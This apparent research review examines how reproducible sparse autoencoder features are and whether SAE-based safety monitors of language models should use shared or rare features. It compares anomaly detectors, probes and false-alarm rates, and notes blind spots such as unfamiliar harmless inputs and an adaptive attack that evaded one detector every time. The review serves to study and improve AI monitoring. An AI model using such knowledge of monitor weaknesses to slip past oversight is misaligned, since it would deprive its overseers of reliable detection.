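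However, frequency alone is a weak predictor of whether a feature will recur. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m and tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, where 0.5 is guessing. Frequency scored 0.61 and crowding scored 0.82. Crowding is a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Six measures together scored 0.87.

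Lim and colleagues found that atoms in crowded regions were more likely to have a match in another dictionary. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for alternative atoms. To check whether crowding makes accidental matches more likely, they randomly rotated the other dictionary, which preserves its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. After the rotation, crowding no longer predicted matches. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

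One explanation Lim and colleagues suggest is that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run needs to represent. But crowding can also come from absorption. If two unrelated child features each absorb the same parent feature at equal strength, the cosine between their atoms rises from 0 to 0.5. Lim and colleagues did not test whether matched features play the same role in the model's computation.

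Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable atoms from one run span a subspace that also captures the unstable atoms from other runs well, so unstable features are not simply noise. They reproduced the effect in 32 dimensions with 100 planted features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs consistently recovered the other 80, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This matches the uniqueness theorems for blocks, but it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same cause.

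### Agreement across sizes and datasets

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* makes the strongest case that flat SAEs recover something in the model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a dictionary of M atoms reproduces every activation with at most K active at a time, and that sparse codes remain distinguishable. They prove that if every set of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no alternative dictionary can use fewer than K atoms per input, and any alternative with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K on some input.

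As with earlier uniqueness theorems, requiring every combination to occur is unrealistic for a dictionary the size of an SAE's. A second theorem, with weaker assumptions, shows that a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common atoms if training comes close to the best possible error, the sparsity is right and no atom almost always accompanies another. A third theorem, on parents and children, shows that the child's direction remains ambiguous but the set of inputs that activate it need not be.

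Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features. The largest SAEs recovered general and specific concepts best, whereas earlier work found more absorption in wider SAEs. One feature, for texts starting with "a", got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest ones, so too strict a sparsity limit may have caused it.

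This is good evidence against the idea that features always split as dictionaries grow. But the SAEs all used the same kind of encoder and loss, so any bias they share would persist across sizes. The overlap between datasets is also hard to judge. Under the theory, a feature can lack a match because its concept is rare in one dataset, so an overlap well below 26% would also have fit the theory.

### Stable features can still be wrong

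If two runs produce different dictionaries, at most one can be the model's one true set of features, but two runs can also agree on the wrong set. For example, runs of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes along which data vary most, can agree on axes that aren't the model's features.

Suppose two concepts vary independently with variance 1, and the cosine between their directions is 0.6. The first PCA axis lies halfway between the two directions, about 27 degrees from each, and has variance 1.6. The second is perpendicular to it, with variance 0.4. PCA returns these two axes every time it runs on the same data, apart from sign, but neither matches a concept's direction. Changing the data is a stricter test than rerunning the method. When Peng and colleagues ran PCA on different datasets, the results usually shared about 1% of their axes and never more than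 15%.

A structured prior can create the same kind of stability. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by Rippel and colleagues about linear autoencoders, which normally determine a subspace but not its axes. If the first feature alone, the first two together, and so on must each reconstruct the data as well as possible, the only solution with perpendicular atoms is the PCA axes. This rule makes the axes reproducible, but it does not make them concepts. Matryoshka SAEs use a coarser version of the rule, so agreement between them would not show that their feature order comes from the model.

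Wang and colleagues also planted 100 features in 80 dimensions. Plain SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the planted features. For a strictly ordered SAE, similarity was higher with the planted features (0.81) than between runs (0.66). The planted features had a clear order of frequency, which suits that design. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAE was more stable than Matryoshka SAEs for roughly the first thousand features but less stable overall.

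Choosing an SAE for its stability can even favour designs with known faults. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. A feature is "stable" if it recurs in at least 95% of other runs and "unstable" if it recurs in at most 5%. The multi-level version uses one dictionary, trained to reconstruct activations at several sparsity levels.

| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
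|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Multi-level TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 design is the most stable, but it explains the least variance and its penalty favors absorption, which can recur in every run because it lowers the loss. Among TopK SAEs, stability was highest with the fewest active features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that setting the limit on active features too low mixes concepts together.

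### Tests of the structure itself

Other tests can separate the model's structure from the method's, but researchers have applied them unevenly.

| Test | Flat | Grouped | Hierarchical | Shared support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted structure that contradicts the prior | Trees, curves and clusters | Straight lines in larger blocks | Unrelated features, but no count of false links | Mild mismatch only |
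| Shuffled or random control | Shuffled features, random atoms, untrained network | Shuffled starting groups | No clear example | Random patches, without an SAE |
| Description length | As the baseline | Yes | No clear example | No clear example |
| New data | Unfamiliar text, separate training sets | Withheld categories | Two text collections | Second set of photographs |
| Intervention on the model | Yes | Yes | Erasing concepts, not testing links | Swapping predictable codes |

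The most direct test of the sceptics' claim is to plant structure that contradicts the prior, because the researcher then knows which groups or links are false. The grouped prior fails this test in some cases. In experiments by Jerpelea and Ananthram, for example, blocks merged unrelated straight-line concepts. They also built a crosscoder with blocks and trained it on two artificial models that shared 64 concepts and each had 32 of their own. The crosscoder often put unrelated concepts, one from each model, into the same block, because each model's decoder could use different dimensions of the block. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer, but the researchers had to decide in advance how many to reserve.

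Tests of hierarchical priors usually use planted data that is also hierarchical. *From Flat to Hierarchical* plants a tree, which tests whether a method can find a tree that exists, but not what it returns when there is none. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs on 3,200 planted features that occurred independently, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, the SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have no hierarchical prior, did as badly as Matryoshka SAEs, so the prior alone can't explain the failure. The researchers did not measure whether the Matryoshka features appeared to form a hierarchy, which would matter most here.

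Shuffled controls show what the score would be without the structure. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reassigns the strengths in a TopK code to different features, in the same way every time, keeping their number and sizes. Reconstruction gets worse, so it matters which feature has which strength. But the paper notes that the same could happen with a learned dictionary whose features have no meaning.

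An untrained network is a more informative control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features remained stable, but automated scoring still rated many features as interpretable. The stable features in the trained model therefore depend on what it learned, but features can be rated interpretable even when the network has learned nothing.

A comparable control for a tree or a set of image regions would keep the number and size of the groups but assign their members at random. If a measure of quality barely changed, it would be measuring the format and not the model. Engels's test with shuffled atoms is the closest equivalent for blocks. For shared supports, Mencattini and colleagues' comparison of neighbouring and random patches is particularly useful because it was made on the activations themselves, before any sparsity prior was applied.

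Fel and colleagues found that small blocks often give a shorter description length than single atoms on DINOv3. But a description of the activations can be compact without being one the model uses.

Testing on new data can expose relations that depend on the text, as Dorrell's tests on other languages and computer code did. If a parent and child are linked in only one collection of texts, the link probably reflects which topics that collection combines. Wang and colleagues compared ordered and Matryoshka SAEs trained on two text collections. They measured whether atoms and their order matched, but not whether the same parents had the same children.

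Structure is better evidence about the model when the method's prior doesn't favour it. Grandien and colleagues recovered partial hierarchies from flat SAEs, and Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in one flat SAE, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The flat prior doesn't reward such links, but the texts themselves may explain them. Any two accurate detectors for potatoes and food would show this pattern, even if the model stored the concepts in unrelated ways.

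Interventions can test whether the model uses a relation, but most have tested only whether features affect its output. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that removing and inserting blocks in vision models affected the expected concepts. But the blocks' boundaries did not match the concepts. Most concepts were split among several blocks, so the researchers had to change many blocks at once.

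Random features can also pass such tests. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the atoms of an SAE at random directions and trained only the rest. The test, on Gemma-2-2B, was to change one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others. A fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, and the version with random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62. A looser version, whose atoms had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, scored up to 0.78. Within that limit, an atom can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to its starting direction. The test also trains a mask to select useful features from a dictionary of 73,728, so the scores may depend as much on the selection as on the features.

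A sharper intervention would target the relation itself. For a hierarchy, researchers could remove the "animal" direction and check whether the model can no longer answer questions that depend on dogs and cats being animals but can still tell them apart. For a block, they could compare the effect of intervening on it with the effect of intervening on the same number of atoms from different blocks. Repeating these tests with randomly assigned parents or blocks would show how much of the effect depends on the learned structure.

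## Should safety monitors rely on shared or idiosyncratic features?

A safety monitor that uses SAE features has to ignore most of them, because a dictionary may hold 16,384 features and only a few are relevant to any one decision. Its designers can keep shared features, which recur across many inputs, training runs or models, or idiosyncratic ones, which appear in only a few. Features that fire on many inputs are more consistent as general alarms, while rare and model-specific features are more useful for finding harms that nobody has labelled yet. When labelled examples of a harm exist, a plain classifier on the raw activations usually works about as well as one that uses either kind of feature.

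### Why common features give steadier alarms

To set an alarm, an operator has to know how a feature normally behaves. In 200,000 safe examples, a feature that fires on 1% of inputs provides 2,000 observations of its normal strength, while one that fires on one input in 100,000 provides about two.

Monitors that read more features also raise more false alarms by chance. Suppose each feature has a threshold that it exceeds on one safe input in 10,000, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever any feature exceeds its threshold. If the features vary independently, a monitor that reads 400 of them raises an alarm on 4% of safe inputs, while one that reads all 16,384 does so on 81%.

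Rare features can also hide a clear signal. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an artificial example in which one feature always separates safe from unsafe inputs, while many others fire at random and equally often on both. With 10,000 random features, each fires on 1% of inputs at a strength of about 0.32. A score based only on the informative feature ranks every unsafe input above every safe one. A score that adds up the deviations of all the features ranks a random pair of one safe and one unsafe input correctly only about 66% of the time, and this falls towards 50% as the number of random features grows. The example favours common features by design, because the informative feature fires on every input.

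If a feature recurs when engineers retrain the SAE, they can keep the rules, descriptions and test results that depend on it. A feature's frequency only weakly predicts whether it will recur, so engineers have to check this directly.

### What a rare feature can add

Suppose 100 out of ten million inputs are requests related to one rare type of harm. A general feature for danger fires on 90 of them but also on 1% of all other inputs, which gives about 100,000 false alarms. A specific feature fires on only 50 of the requests but on one in 100,000 other inputs, which gives about 100 false alarms. About a third of the specific feature's alarms are real, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the general feature's.

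A designer who keeps only the features most common in safe data would discard the more specific feature. With absorption, the general feature may also fail to fire on the inputs that the specific feature covers. Keeping only features shared across models raises the same concern, because a behaviour that fine-tuning adds to one model may show most clearly in a feature that no other model has.

It is hard to verify that a rare feature is reliable. If it never fires on 200,000 safe inputs, its true rate of firing on such inputs could still be as high as 1.5 in 100,000, at the 95% confidence level. An SAE may also have no feature for the harm, since it learns only from its training data.

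### An anomaly detector trained on safe data

Most safety classifiers learn from labelled unsafe examples, so they may fail on harms the labels don't cover. Chen and colleagues treat the problem as anomaly detection, in which a detector learns what safe data look like and flags whatever differs. For each of six language models, they recorded the activation at the last token of each of the model's own responses. They then trained a separate SAE, with an L1 penalty and 16,384 features, on about 206,000 safe examples.

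Their central assumption, local sparsity, is that the safe inputs with codes close to a given code together activate, on average, far fewer features than the dictionary contains. This is a looser version of shared support, since neighbouring inputs can use different features as long as they draw on the same small pool. The SAE has an ordinary flat prior, and the grouping comes afterwards.

The simplest version of the detector works as follows:

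1. Divide the safe codes into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each code to its nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its codes.
2. Count how often each feature fires across all the safe data, and keep the 25 to 400 most frequent. This list is the mask, and every cluster uses the same one.
3. Assign a new input to the nearest cluster centre, using all the features.
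4. Add up the absolute differences between the input and the centre over the masked features, and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

If the centre is (2, 1, 0) on three masked features and the input is (2, 3, 0.5), the score is 2.5.

Chen and colleagues also tested two versions with a different mask for each cluster. One keeps the features that fire most often within the cluster. The other learns which features best rebuild the cluster's activations. On four of the models, it also learns low-rank adapters, which are small adjustments to the encoder and decoder. The learned version's score is the reconstruction error, so it increases with whatever part of the activation the chosen features can't rebuild.

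### Does locality help?

The researchers tested the detectors on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unsafe input gets a higher score than a random safe one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1. The table gives averages over the five larger models, which have 8 to 26 billion parameters.

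| Detector | Reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned masks and adapters for each cluster | SAE features | 0.909 |
| One mask of frequent features for all clusters | SAE features | 0.904 |
| Mixture of Gaussians (a density model) | Raw activations | 0.903 |
| Single Gaussian | Raw activations | 0.893 |
| Clusters without a mask | SAE features | 0.860 |
| Mask of frequent features for each cluster | SAE features | 0.790 |

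These results fit poorly with the paper's emphasis on locality. Giving each cluster its own most frequent features is the most direct way to use local sparsity, but it did worse than using no mask, while the shared mask did far better. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, either explicitly or through its built-in assumptions. However, a mixture of Gaussians divides the data into regions without selecting a sparse set of features in any of them. A single Gaussian doesn't divide the data at all, and its average is only 0.016 below the best.

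One possible reason local frequency masks failed is that they ignore features that are rare in one cluster but common elsewhere, which would reveal an input that doesn't belong. Another is that the features being summed differ between clusters, which makes it harder to use the same threshold everywhere.

The clusters have a simpler structure than the full dataset. On LLaMA3-8B, 72 dimensions capture 90% of the variance among all SAE codes, while the median for a single cluster, measured on its own most frequent features, is 22 dimensions. Part of that drop comes from clustering alone, since each cluster contains similar inputs. But the features that describe a cluster compactly were not the best for spotting intruders.

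The learned version supports locality better, but its average lead over the shared mask is only 0.005. It was clearly ahead on Gemma 4 26B (0.904 against 0.856) and behind on LLaMA3-8B (0.912 against 0.937). Its success also doesn't show that local features carry the signal, because its score is a reconstruction error and part of the signal may lie in what those features leave out.

All these figures are probably optimistic for someone who has only safe data, because Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the size of the mask by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. Mask size had a large effect. With 100 clusters, the shared mask scored 0.378 on Qwen3-8B with 50 features and 0.915 with 200, but on GPT-oss-20B it scored 0.875 with 50 and 0.748 with 200.

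### How many safe examples the detector needs

The paper's theorem compares the shared-mask detector with an ideal version fitted to unlimited safe data, using the same threshold for both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two disagree on at most a share η + Lε of safe inputs, where

ε = ρ + √(2s / (nπ)) × (v + B√(2 ln(4K/δ)))

Here n is the number of safe examples, K is the number of clusters and π is the share of inputs in the smallest cluster. Local sparsity is measured by s, the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster. The constant v bounds the typical distance from a cluster's centre, B bounds the greatest distance, and L measures how many safe inputs lie close to the threshold. The terms η and ρ represent clustering errors, whose size the theorem does not specify. If s quadruples, the detector needs four times as many examples to keep the middle term the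 same size.

The size of the dictionary, p, matters only for finding the right mask, which requires

n ≥ 8 ln(4p/δ) / γ²

where γ is the difference in firing frequency between the last feature in the mask and the first one left out. (The theorem also requires nπ to be at least 8 ln(4K/δ).) With 16,384 features, δ = 0.05 and a gap of one percentage point, n must be at least 1.1 million. Doubling the dictionary raises this by only 5%, which is why thousands of extra features need not ruin the method.

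The gap is a bigger problem. A mask of 400 features spreads frequencies between 0 and 100% over 400 steps, so the average step is at most 0.25 percentage points. With a gap that size, the theorem requires about 18 million safe examples, but Chen and colleagues had about 165,000 for fitting. The detector may still work well without the guarantee, because choosing the 401st feature instead of the 400th would hardly change the score.

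The theorem also covers only the shared mask, so it gives no reason to prefer local features. It applies only to safe inputs, and as the paper acknowledges, local sparsity can't establish whether unsafe inputs look unusual.

### What the scores mean for false alarms

The shared mask's AUROC of 0.937 on LLaMA3-8B is high, but a detector with that score can still raise more false alarms than correct ones when unsafe inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unsafe, and an operator sets the threshold so that 5% of safe inputs trigger an alarm. The 9,900 safe inputs then produce 495 false alarms, whichever detector the operator uses.

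| Detector on LLaMA3-8B | Unsafe inputs caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Gaussians | 38 | 7% |
| Learned masks and adapters | 45 | 8% |
| One shared mask | 46 | 9% |
| Supervised linear probe, raw activations | 75 | 13% |
| Supervised linear probe, SAE features | 90 | 15% |
| Supervised two-layer network, raw activations | 91 | 16% |

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations or features. In the paper's main comparison, a supervised linear probe trained on SAE features detects about twice as many unsafe inputs as the shared mask. SAE features clearly help a linear probe here, but a two-layer network does equally well without them.

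If only ten of the 10,000 inputs were unsafe, the shared mask would catch about five of them and raise roughly 500 false alarms. How many it catches also depends on the mix of harms. The figure of 46 weights the three harm categories equally. In a later test that pooled all the unsafe examples, the same detector caught only 14% of them at the same false-positive rate.

### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

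An anomaly detector flags unusual inputs, which are often harmless. Chen and colleagues added two harmless sources that the detector had not seen, one with everyday situations to complete and one with ordinary requests for help. The shared-mask detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. On three models it was below 0.5, so the detector usually ranked a harmless input above a harmful one. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe inputs, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of inputs from the new sources.

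The repair needs a few labelled examples. For each cluster, the researchers replace the score s with a·s + b and fit a and b by logistic regression. Where a cluster has few labels, the method pulls its a and b towards values fitted to all clusters together. The adjustment has to differ between clusters because a single increasing adjustment would leave the ranking of inputs unchanged.

With labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.990 for the shared-mask and learned-mask detectors. The learned-mask detector beat the supervised probe on all six models. The method works because unsafe and new harmless inputs concentrate in different clusters. Half of the unsafe examples lay in two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones lay in one to three others. Lowering the scores in the clusters where new harmless inputs concentrate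 therefore removes false alarms with little loss of detection.

This is the paper's best evidence that locality matters. But only the interpretation of the score varies between clusters, and the shared-mask version still uses the same features everywhere. The repaired detector is also no longer trained on safe data alone. One per cent comes to about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 harmless ones, and the procedure also uses half of the familiar safe data. The test inputs came from the same sources as the labels, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle a third unfamiliar source.

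### Known harms

When labelled examples of a harm are available, the main alternative to SAE features is a probe trained on the raw activations. The probe learns whatever direction best separates the labels, so there is no need to choose between shared and idiosyncratic features.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and activations from Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes read the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. To imitate a practitioner, they used validation data to pick the best of five non-SAE methods for each task. When they added SAE probes to the options, the SAE probe was selected on 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

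Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit from SAE features with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half the labels flipped. They had expected the features to help most when training data were poor. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, SAE probes often did worse than plain probes.

One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature achieved an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but this dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase. A feature can therefore recur across thousands of English inputs without being shared across languages. A designer who wants a monitor to cover several languages has to test whether its features fire in each of them, since a high firing rate in one language doesn't guarantee it.

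In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful intent in prompts, then tested them on new datasets and new types of disguise. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on those prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. If so, no selection of the SAE's features, common or rare, could fully recover it.

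Later comparisons are mixed. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), SAE features from Gemma-2-27B generally detected deception as well as raw activations did, or slightly worse. The main exception was a setting where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals, and some SAE probes did better there. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for personal information, trained on synthetic data, carried over to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire sells interpretability services, so an independent replication would be valuable.

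Weak baselines explain some of the results that favour SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token of the prompt but restricted the plain probe to the last one, the SAE probe won on 19.6% of datasets. Its share fell to 8.7% once the plain probe could also weigh all the tokens. However, a commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* objected that using one layer for every task is unfair to SAEs, because a concept might need only a few features at some other layer, and the wrong layer hurts a sparse probe more than a dense one.

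The most direct comparison of shared and input-specific features is for detecting topics, not harms. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained small detectors to label every token of a conversation with one of seven business topics. The detectors read 150 features from each of ten layers, either the same 150 for every token or the 150 strongest for each token. The table gives the F1 score for Gemma 3 4B, averaged over the topics, for three types of detector.

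| Input to the detector | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same features for all tokens, chosen by total activity | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Same features for all tokens, chosen with topic labels | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Each token's strongest features | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 14.9 to 42.5 |
| Raw activations | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 7.6 to 20.7 |

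How the researchers chose the shared features mattered more than whether the features were shared. The most active features are not always the informative ones, and using labels to select features corrected this without making the detector larger. The gap between the two selection methods widened on text that Gemma wrote. The recurrent detector assigned 69% of tokens to a topic the user had asked about when it used the most active features, and 95% when it used the label-selected ones. Raw activations were just as accurate as the best SAE inputs, so the shared features' advantage is a smaller detector whose inputs people can look up by name.

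When a monitor targets a known harm, whether features recur across SAE training runs matters only if people need to read or maintain the monitor's rules. A probe on raw activations doesn't use the SAE's dictionary, so retraining the SAE can't break it.

### Unknown harms

People can train a probe only for a harm they have already thought of, whereas an SAE lists concepts without being told what to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) uses this distinction to reconcile the conflicting results about SAEs, attributing the negative ones to tasks that act on known concepts. On this view, the comparisons with probes are weak evidence against using SAEs to search for new harms.

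SAE features have led to some small discoveries of this kind. Smith and colleagues used them to notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets, and removed the difference before it could mislead their probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset had labelled as grammatical. On those mislabelled sentences, this one feature beat both a plain probe and a probe with 128 SAE features. But plain probes could also reveal the wrong labels, so SAEs made the search more convenient but were not essential.

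Common features have performed better for a general alarm that runs on every input. Dropping the rarer features from the detector by Chen and colleagues never lowered AUROC by more than 0.014. It raised AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss-20B and 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B, and made almost no difference on the other three large models. However, the test covered three broad categories rather than rare harms, so a feature that matters for one unusual harm in a million inputs would have had no visible effect on the average.

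The paper's explanation of what the detector responds to has the same gap. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe inputs activate nearly the same features at different strengths, with a median overlap of at least 0.94 on every model. But this comparison covers only features that are in the shared mask and fire on more than half of the safe or unsafe inputs in a cluster, so it can't reveal a feature that fires only on a few unsafe inputs.

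Accuracy on known categories is also a poor guide to how a monitor responds to something new. Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk that belonged to none of their seven topics, then checked whether the detectors became less confident. The convolutional detector that used each token's strongest features had the highest F1 score of any SAE-based detector, but its confidence separated the inserted text from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.54. The same detector type reached 0.81 to 0.92 when it used shared features chosen by a group lasso. The other two detector types showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of features, so the weakness may be specific to this combination of detector and features rather than common to all detectors that use input-specific features.

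It makes sense to use common features for the alarm and rare ones to search logged inputs, where a person can check each candidate and a false lead does little damage. Researchers should check that a rare feature reappears in other training runs before relying on it, since an accident of one run can look like a discovery. Once they have confirmed enough examples of a harm, they can train a supervised probe to detect it instead.

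Whether an SAE learns a rare feature depends on its training data. Chen and colleagues trained their SAEs only on safe responses, which gave the SAEs little opportunity to learn features for specific harms. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach with reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Because safety data are scarce, they first trained an SAE on 100 million tokens of general text, then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They judged 32 of its 16,384 features relevant to safety. The method relies on labelled pairs, so it is better suited to finding more features for a known category of harm than to discovering a new category.

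None of this evidence covers people who try to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their detector is robust to evasion, and in a test with an adaptive attack it flagged none of the 50 attempts on either of two models.

### Changes after fine-tuning

To find out what fine-tuning changed, model-specific features are the natural place to look, with the features both models share serving as a baseline. Model-specific features are also the most likely to be wrong, because some crosscoders label shared concepts as unique to one model. A feature that appears to be new should therefore fire on inputs where the two models behave differently, and it should reappear when researchers retrain the crosscoder.

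Monitoring a fine-tuned model with an older dictionary carries the opposite risk. Google DeepMind trained the original SAEs for its chat model on that model's activations on ordinary text, not conversations. Smith and colleagues suspected that these SAEs lacked features specific to chat, so they continued training them on conversations. The extra training closed about half the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe in detecting harmful intent. Training new SAEs from scratch on conversations, or resetting some of the old features to make room for new ones, worked about as well. The SAEs evidently needed conversational data, but even the adapted versions missed something that the linear probe could use.

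That experiment tested whether an SAE suits a chat model, not whether a monitor can notice a harmful change that fine-tuning introduced. A detector fitted to the earlier model's safe activations might flag such a change as an anomaly, but the results on unfamiliar inputs suggest it might equally flag every harmless change. An operator would need examples of the new model's normal behaviour to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

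Sharing a monitor between models is even harder. Mallagundla and Patel cite Jack Gallifant and colleagues, who found that safety classifiers built on SAE features transferred from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version, but those two models belong to the same family. Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of their six models, so their results don't test whether any features are common to all of them. The scores were also on different scales. The threshold that flagged 5% of safe inputs was 18.9 for Gemma 4 26B and 2,094 for GPT-oss-20B, so an operator who switches models has to refit both the threshold and the features.
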